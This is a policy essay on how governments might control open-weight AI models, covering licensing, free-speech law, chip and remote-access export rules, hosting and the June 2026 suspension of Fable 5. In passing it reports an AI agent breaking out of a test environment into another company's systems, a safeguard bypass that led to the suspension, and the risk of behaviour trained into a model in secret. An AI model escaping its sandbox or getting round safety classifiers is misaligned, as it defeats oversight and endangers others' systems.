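Both kinds of law formally apply to foreign developers that offer models in their territory. But a developer with no business in Europe or California has little to lose by ignoring them, and people there can still download its model weights. The duties work best on companies that want to sell other products in the same market.

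### A licence to publish

Under a licensing system, an agency would decide whether a model's risks were acceptable before its weights could be published. This is the strongest control over the file itself, because a refusal stops public copies from being made. California came close to adopting a similar rule in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. According to Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a developer could either certify that its model lacked certain extremely hazardous abilities or take precautions against their misuse. Hardly anyone could have taken those precautions after publishing the weights, so developers would in effect have had to keep dangerous models closed.

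Federal law does not require a licence to release an AI model, but the government may now require one in practice for closed models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the Commerce Department imposed its controls on Anthropic's models ten days after the June order ruled out mandatory licensing. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider launch in July. The think tank, which opposes the administration, argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after what had happened to Anthropic.

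The example shows that in an informal system, outsiders don't know the standard, and a company that the president dislikes has no obvious way to challenge a refusal. "Licensing system" may be a little strong for one order and one request. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, including on open models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

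A formal licence would be fairer, but at present it would do little to protect Americans unless other countries had one too. In early December 2026, the best American open model was about three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. If a US agency had refused to license the American model, American users would have lost a domestic option, but an attacker who wanted that level of general ability could easily have downloaded the better Chinese model.

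That calculation would change if an American company wanted to publish a model ahead of every other open one. Refusing it a licence would then delay everyone's access, probably by months, until someone else caught up. A delay of a few months may do little to justify a refusal in biology, where defenders need years, but in software it could give companies time to fix the most serious flaws first. Licensing is also more useful if its threshold is based on the total risk from all published models, not only the risk each release adds.

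### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a licence requirement for releasing weights would have to survive the First Amendment, under which needing government permission to publish is the most suspect kind of restriction on speech. Courts have disagreed for years over whether files for printing guns are speech. The question is harder for model weights because, unlike gun files, they are not directly designed by people or readable by them.

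The case against protection starts from that difference. The Lawfare essay on SB 1047 argues that publishing a model's weights conveys no particular message, because no human writes them or can read them. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) contrasts weights, which mainly instruct a machine, with source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to one another. On this view, a safety law regulates what a model does, and courts should uphold it if it serves an important interest without restricting much more expression than necessary.

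Another essay in Lawfare argues for protection on the grounds that language models are models of expressive activity, or "pure speech". It concludes that they have a claim to strict scrutiny, under which the government would have to prove that a restriction served a compelling interest and that no milder one would do. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants lawyers to look for test cases on whether making, distributing and using frontier AI are protected expression. He thinks the old slogan that code is speech is inadequate for this.

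The argument against free-speech protection seems stronger for the raw file of weights. A list of numbers that nobody can read is a poor example of a message, even if the numbers come from human writing. But people also use the file as a tool for writing, and the scholars who defend SB 1047 accept that tools for expression get some protection. They agree that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. A licensing rule based on a model's ability to help make a weapon would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge than one based on its political answers.

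*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats it as unsettled whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because a court might take years to decide, and its ruling could then invalidate an entire system built without those protections. The protections would also limit favouritism, even if weights turned out not to be speech.

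The Supreme Court's usual requirements for licensing speech come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Applied to weights, they would mean roughly the following:

- The law states clearly what makes a model too dangerous to publish, so that officials can't refuse one because they dislike its maker.
- The agency has a short, fixed time to decide.
- If it refuses, it must go to court promptly and prove its case there. The developer doesn't have to prove that the model is safe.
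- The court rules quickly, and any restraint before then only preserves the existing situation.

The first and third requirements fit badly with the present federal tests, which are classified. A developer can't easily contest a score on a test it isn't allowed to see. Judges do review secret evidence in other cases, but an agency would probably have to publish at least the abilities it tests and the level it considers unacceptable. The deadline is difficult because if the agency misses it and the model is released by default, the agency can't undo the release by winning in court later.

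Regulation also faces legal obstacles besides free speech. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. One line of cases requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic importance, so an agency that tried to license models under an old statute would take a considerable risk.

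### The July 2026 argument over a ban

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within days, there were reports that some US officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open models. Moonshot was accused of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over this practice, known as distillation, which he called theft.

Nvidia responded by organising an open letter dated 24 July, which Microsoft posted as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land initially counted 77 signatory organisations, and the list later passed 200. The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still opposes prohibition, arguing that closed models can also fail or be breached and that relying on a few closed suppliers would create single points of failure.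 It calls for wider access to computing power and narrow legal remedies against unlawful copying.

Many signatories would profit from more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and DoorDash had been using dozens of Chinese open models. Closed developers had interests too. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including Sacks, saw these developers' calls for scrutiny as an attempt to shut out competitors. OpenAI and Google signed the letter some days late, and Anthropic did not sign it.

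Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on 27 July, writing that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". His main worry was that an authoritarian state would build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. That could happen whether or not the weights are open, and the most dangerous model might be one its makers never publish. His second worry was misuse, which open weights can make worse. But he argued that a ban on American companies would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

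Amodei instead proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejected the letter's assumption that wide access favours defenders. He argued that in biology an attacker might need only a capable model and widely available materials, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute.

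Mike Masnick (2026), who runs the technology site Techdirt, accuses Anthropic in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* of wanting to ban whatever makes open models good. He regards distillation as a form of learning and finds complaints about it odd from an industry that trained on other people's books. He also doubts the specific accusation, because the Anthropic model in question had been out only briefly before K3 appeared and was offline for part of that time. He thinks restrictions would leave the world building on non-American tools. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that objecting to capability in the wrong state's hands may be good American policy but is not a safety argument.

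That last criticism is fair for Amodei's first worry, about who leads, but it doesn't apply to his second, since his testing proposal would cover American and Chinese models alike. A more serious difficulty is deciding whether a developer may publish a model that fails the test. If it may, the test is a disclosure rule like California's. Otherwise the test is a licence, and refusing one to an open developer without a paid service could be very close to a ban. Amodei also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would suffer from them too, but so far that is only a hope.

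ComplexDiscovery reports that an AI agent broke out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face's systems that month. This gave the critics another argument, since the breach did not require open weights. The incident is good evidence that closed models need their own controls, but it provides little evidence about whether publishing such a model would be safe.

### Dependence on China

No general ban followed. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over the distillation claims. Congress had meanwhile been considering milder measures. Newsday reported that a bill from June 2025 would keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. Another bill, which advanced in September 2026, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese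 ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

The House chairs went further on 20 November with 12 recommendations, Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. These include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also want an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

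The House chairs mainly warn about dependence on Chinese models. They compare the models with DJI's drones and with Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. They fear that Chinese developers, which lose money with state support, will raise prices or tighten terms once American companies rely on them. They also warn that ordinary tests may not detect differences in how a foreign model behaves.

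The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it if the developer raises prices, closes down or falls out with the US government. But the company still depends on the developer for new versions, and if there are none, it faces the work of moving to another model. Hidden behaviour is the stronger concern for a power station or a defence contractor, because owning a copy does not protect against a flaw that somebody trained into it.

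The chairs also worry about misuse, and cite the attacks on South Korean banks as a warning. Their procurement rule would do almost nothing about misuse, because it applies to federal contractors. The bank attackers would have had the same models even if every American company had stopped using them. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 despite having long been on the US trade blacklist. Mandatory tests or better defences would address misuse. Because purchasing rules address dependence, officials should judge them by whether they make important systems easier to trust and replace.

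On that standard, the recommendation is fairly modest and probably workable. The government has much more freedom to choose what it buys than to restrict speech. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* quotes two analysts who prefer purchasing rules and published security findings to an outright ban, which one of them thinks could violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in 2025, but mainly because the app collected Americans' data for a company subject to Chinese control. A model that runs on an American company's own servers doesn't have to send anything to China. The hard part of a purchasing rule will be enforcing it, because a supplier may not know that a renamed model in its software began as a Chinese one.

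An essay in Lawfare describes how Beijing's promotion of AI as a global public good is coming into conflict with the danger of more capable models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's strongest models will not stay freely downloadable. If he is right, China's restrictions would slow the spread of new capabilities more than any American rule on publication could. They would also leave companies that had built on Chinese models with ageing copies and a reason to pay for the new ones.

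## Controls on computing power, exports and hosting

A rule on publishing weights binds only the developers a government can reach, and the best open models come from China. But a developer needs thousands of chips to train a leading model, and a user needs somewhere to download it and a computer large enough to run it. Identifiable companies supply most of these things, so governments have looked for chokepoints among them.

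### Chips for training

Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and officials can count the chips when they are shipped. The United States requires a licence to export them to China and some other countries. According to the House Select Committee on China, Chinese firms still can't make the best chips at the scale they need, so they depend on foreign cloud computing. If so, Chinese developers have few ways to train a leading model without American technology.

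People disagree about what the licences have achieved. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Chinese models caught up during three years of chip restrictions, perhaps because the restrictions forced their developers to work at lower cost. The select committee says weak chips are holding Chinese models back. Both could be right, because nobody knows how good the models would be if their developers could buy all the chips they wanted. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* takes a middle position, that export controls may gain time but can't decide who leads. The chip shortage did force Moonshot to stop taking new subscribers.

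The chip shortage may also encourage open release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that a Chinese company with limited chips struggles to serve its customers while it trains the next model. Such a company gives up less revenue by letting others run its model on their own computers. Chip controls could therefore reduce the number of strong Chinese models but increase the share that are open. Nobody has measured which effect matters more.

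Officials can see who receives a large shipment of chips but not what the buyer trains on them. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) asks anyone applying for some chip licences to list remote users with links to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The recipient must also screen its remote users, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment. These checks make sense for a data centre, but they would miss someone who alters an existing model, which took only two chips in the experiments on filtered training data.

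Chip controls also become less effective over time at restricting any given level of ability. If the computing power needed to reach that level halves every eight months, as in the estimate Kembery cites, matching a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 1,250 in two years. Chip controls can therefore delay the first models with a new ability much better than they can stop later developers from matching them.

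### The rule on remote use of chips

A Chinese company that can rent chips in another country's data centre doesn't have to import them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export licensing, restricted such rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) describes the rule's aim as bringing remote access into line with the limits on shipping chips.

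Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence. In May, BIS (2026) had told bona fide operators that they did not have to stop their ongoing activities.

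BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open models, is 3 terabytes and would fit in the memory of 38 H100s. A Chinese company could therefore run several copies of it without reaching the threshold, but would struggle to train a successor.

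The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are networked to work as one. Training is hard to split across unconnected sites because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but a company can easily send different customers' requests to different sites, so the rule should limit training more than everyday use. The word "know" weakens the rule because a front company can hide its parent, as the Islamic State's buyers did with drone parts. However, a customer that wants hundreds of chips for months should attract more questions.

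The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Losing all access is the worst case, since BIS may grant licences and some data centres may find ways round the rule. A longer gap would give defenders more time before Moonshot's next model, but other developers could still publish theirs, and every model already released would stay in use.

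### Rented computers, download sites and closed services

Most people who want to run the largest open models have to rent computers. Webster says the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to work at full capacity. Renting 40 chips at $3 per chip-hour costs only $120 an hour, which many criminals could afford. The control therefore depends on the rental company's customer records, which police can request later.

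A cloud company knows who pays and how much computing power they use, but normally not what they ask the models they run. An attacker who rents 40 chips for a weekend looks much like a start-up testing a product. The company can scan for known malware, respond to complaints and close accounts. It could also inspect what customers run, but hospitals and law firms rent computers partly because they expect the company not to do this.

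Cloud controls no longer restrict a capability once it can run on a home computer. Under the US *AI Diffusion Rule*, which BIS issued in 2025 and which was later abandoned, cloud companies were to treat requests from certain foreign customers for help training a model with export-controlled weights as a warning sign. A customer who only wanted to run a published model would not have triggered that warning.

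Sites that host weights can see who uploads a model and, if they require an account, who downloads it, but not what happens to it afterwards. They also have a great many models to check. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate* reports that developers have made more than 200,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Most are presumably harmless, but a version without safeguards may look like any other until somebody tests it.

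Removing models from hosting sites works slightly better for large files than for small ones. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take almost three days to download and a 4-gigabyte model about five minutes. A small model can therefore spread through ordinary file sharing, while a large one needs somebody to pay for storage and traffic, which Chinese sites could do. Lawfare mentions making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This would give American sites a reason to remove whole families of models that lawful users need, while determined users would go elsewhere.

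The company behind a closed model can see far more than any of these businesses, because every request passes through its computers. Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days for Fable 5, the version of its best model that it sold to the general public in June 2026, to study attempts to get round the safeguards. It also used classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, which gives some protection when a classifier makes a mistake.

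This caution makes the product less helpful to lawful users. Fable 5 may refuse to help programmers find flaws in their own software, while an attacker can use an open model that refuses nothing. As open models improve, a closed service's safeguards prevent less harm but still inconvenience the same customers.

### Why export law leaves out published weights

US export rules cover information and software as well as goods, so in principle they could cover model weights. But they exempt material that is already public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this exemption to the free-speech principle that people should have access to information. The exemption is also practical, because requiring a licence to send a file to Brazil is pointless if anyone in Brazil can download it.

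The 2025 rule created the first export category for model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, as Perkins Coie notes, did not control open-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe a second exemption, for closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Each stronger open model would therefore have exempted more closed models. This moving baseline, which critics of marginal risk complain about, was fairly sensible here because restricting a closed model protects little if foreigners can download a better one.

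The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule on remote access formally deleted the category for weights. Congress or BIS could still write a rule that covers weights before they are published. The government already requires an export licence to post certain gun files, so the exception for public material isn't absolute. But an article in Just Security objected that export controls on open models would end open access by requiring developers to check their users' identities, and would do little about misuse within the United States.

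### The directive that switched off two closed models

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

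Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, show how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check. If the result is right, this bypass added almost no risk, and the order cut off hundreds of millions of people from a product while the same demonstration could still be produced with other models.

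On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about serious bypasses.

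The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked it. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, but restricted foreigners from every country.

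Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to their country. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not the technology. The government's best reply is probably that those answers make distillation possible. But export rules on releases to foreigners within the United States don't cover compiled software, even though a skilled person can work out much of the original code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but a court may never settle the question because the order is no longer in force.

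The November rule is an end-use control on chips, meaning that the licence requirement depends on what the chips are for. BIS therefore doesn't have to show that using a computer from abroad is an export.

Critics expected the June directive to drive users to open models. The Chinese developer Z.AI published GLM-5.2 the following day and advertised that customers anywhere could use it. Graylin and Rosenwasser say this was no coincidence. The marketing may well have been a response, but Z.AI almost certainly built the model before the directive. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Their article appeared on 1 July, so nearly all of that rise must have come before the directive could have had much effect.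 The loss of trust they describe is plausible, but these figures don't measure it.

The episode shows how unevenly export law applies. Giving someone a closed model's weights is probably an export in the ordinary sense, but the exception for public material applies once the developer publishes them. The government instead used its powers on a hosted service, where the legal argument was weakest and the company could already watch for misuse.

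### Where export controls might still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but "only at the right chokepoints". This usefully corrects the view that open weights make export controls obsolete. Of the things a developer or user needs, training chips come closest to meeting the conditions under which drug controls worked best. Rented computing power has more suppliers, but customers have to keep paying for it.

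China may now make the most important export decisions about open weights. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but not foreigners' use of one through a website, app or programming interface. The June directive, by contrast, treated use of a hosted model as an export.

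Simplified licensing could be a formality or a real check. Webster argued in August that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and so must have judged the risks of the models released by then acceptable. He thought a serious hacking threat to Chinese interests could change that judgment. Licensing would give officials a regular occasion to reconsider it. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, so the government will learn something about planned exports before it decides how strict to be.

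Both countries' rules are mainly about rivalry between states. The American rule on remote access depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it doesn't cover an individual fraudster in the United States. Even a criminal in China could rent a few dozen chips and stay far below the threshold. China's ministry did list preventing misuse among its aims, and a slower flow of new open models would give everyone more time to prepare. But the rules affect individuals indirectly, so officials shouldn't count them as a defence against crime or terrorism without evidence that they work.

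### Stopping the harm instead of the model

Another proposal is to control the physical steps an attacker has to take, without restricting models. Screening DNA orders is the clearest example. Such controls avoid arguments about whether model weights are speech, and they place little burden on people who use AI to write letters or translate contracts.

The main objection is that computer attacks and fraud have no comparable physical step. The attacker needs no laboratory and places no order that a shop could find suspicious. Without the physical step, the model in the worked example would raise the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8, instead of from 0.01 to 0.04.

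The objection is right about physical steps, but controls outside the model can still help. A fraudster has to receive money, and a bank can delay an unusual transfer or freeze an account regardless of who or what wrote the message. Attackers who demand a ransom also have to collect it. Spying and sabotage are harder to stop this way because the attacker needs no payment. In the South Korean bank attacks, for example, blocking a payment could not have undone the exposure of records. For such attacks, the best control is to fix the flaw before anyone uses it.

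Giving defenders a capable model first is attractive because one repair by a large software company can protect millions of customers. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, and at the end of June, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. The approach works only while closed models are ahead of open ones.

Someone also has to choose which defenders get access. Steptoe notes that the list of 20 was not public and that nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. A town's water company or a bank in Kenya is unlikely to be on such a list, and may be easier to attack than the companies that are. The International Center for Law & Economics argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. This could help small organisations, which may be unable to join a closed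 programme, but many of them also lack the staff to run an open model or act on what it finds.

The June directive temporarily made the problem worse by switching off Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. The security teams who were supposed to have Mythos 5 first lost access to it and waited two weeks for the partial exemption. AI Village, a group of security specialists, helped draft an open letter on 14 June asking the government to reconsider, according to its statement *On Fable and Export Controls*. A rule meant to give defenders an advantage should at least exempt them from the start.

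Early access is useful only if defenders act on it. For many of the South Korean financial firms with security deficiencies, a list of flaws might have been less useful than the money and staff to fix them. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel likewise recommends that governments prepare society for stronger open models as well as improve technical safeguards. Such preparation also helps against closed models and human hackers.

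### Comparing the chokepoints

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence about each technology. "Necessity" means how many routes to the capability pass through the chokepoint, and "visibility" means how much of a possible misuse the person controlling it can see.

| Chokepoint | Necessity | Ease of substitution | Visibility | Cost to lawful users | How long control lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
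| Border traders | High for bulk goods, low for drones | Medium | Medium | Low if officials pick the right people | Probably months |
| Gun kits | Medium; highest for beginners | High | Medium | Low | Years for new sales; old kits still work |
| 3D printers | High for printed guns, low for guns in general | High | Low | Medium to high | Unknown |
| DNA suppliers | High for made-to-order DNA | Medium | High | Low for institutions, higher for amateurs | Years, until benchtop machines improve |
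| Chips for training | High for new leading models, none for published ones | Low for now | High for large buyers | Medium | Years for the newest models, less for any fixed ability |
| Cloud providers | High for the largest models, low for small ones | Medium | Medium | Low to medium | Roughly 5 to 9 months for each new ability |
| Hosting sites | Low to medium | High | Low | Low for one file, high for a whole family | Days or weeks for a popular model |
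| Pre-release decisions | High for that model | High if a rival is as good | High before release, very low after | High | About 3 to 7 months if rivals publish |

Substitution for DNA suppliers gets a medium rating because some suppliers don't screen, and because the Reedley laboratory got its pathogens from companies that sell biological samples. Many people would rate it low, since making long pieces of DNA takes skill and expensive equipment. The control is much stronger than the rating indicates for a buyer who needs a particular made-to-order sequence and doesn't know which suppliers are lax.

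The low rating for chip substitution depends on China's chip industry staying behind. Developers can also save computing power through distillation. A critic could reasonably choose "medium", especially since Chinese open models are only months behind. But Chinese developers probably wouldn't rent American chips abroad if they had a good alternative at home.

Cloud providers get a medium rating for visibility because they know who their customers are but seldom monitor what they do. The largest open models lag by three to seven months, and models for home computers lag by about a year, according to an August 2025 figure. The time limit is the difference between these two lags. An attacker who needs the best open model will have to rent computing power for longer.

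The rating for hosting sites is harsh because it describes a model that people want, although removal discourages many casual users. Thousands of people may have a famous model by the end of the first day, so removing it is much less likely to work. If a site removes an obscure altered version within an hour, before anyone has copied it, the control can be permanent.

Controls on printers and gun kits both get a high rating for substitution, but the people finding substitutes would be different. Someone who can't buy a kit has to find the parts separately or learn to print, which may put off a beginner. People who already print guns can keep using their old machines. The cost rating for printer controls is more contested. It would be medium if the software rarely blocked harmless objects and high if it often did, and nobody will know which until New York's experts have tested it.

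Pre-release decisions place a heavy burden on researchers and small firms if the developer withholds the weights altogether. A three-month delay is much less of a burden, particularly if they can use the model through a service in the meantime. The delay could still cover most of the time before a rival publishes something similar, so for software flaws it may bring nearly the same benefit as a refusal to release the weights.
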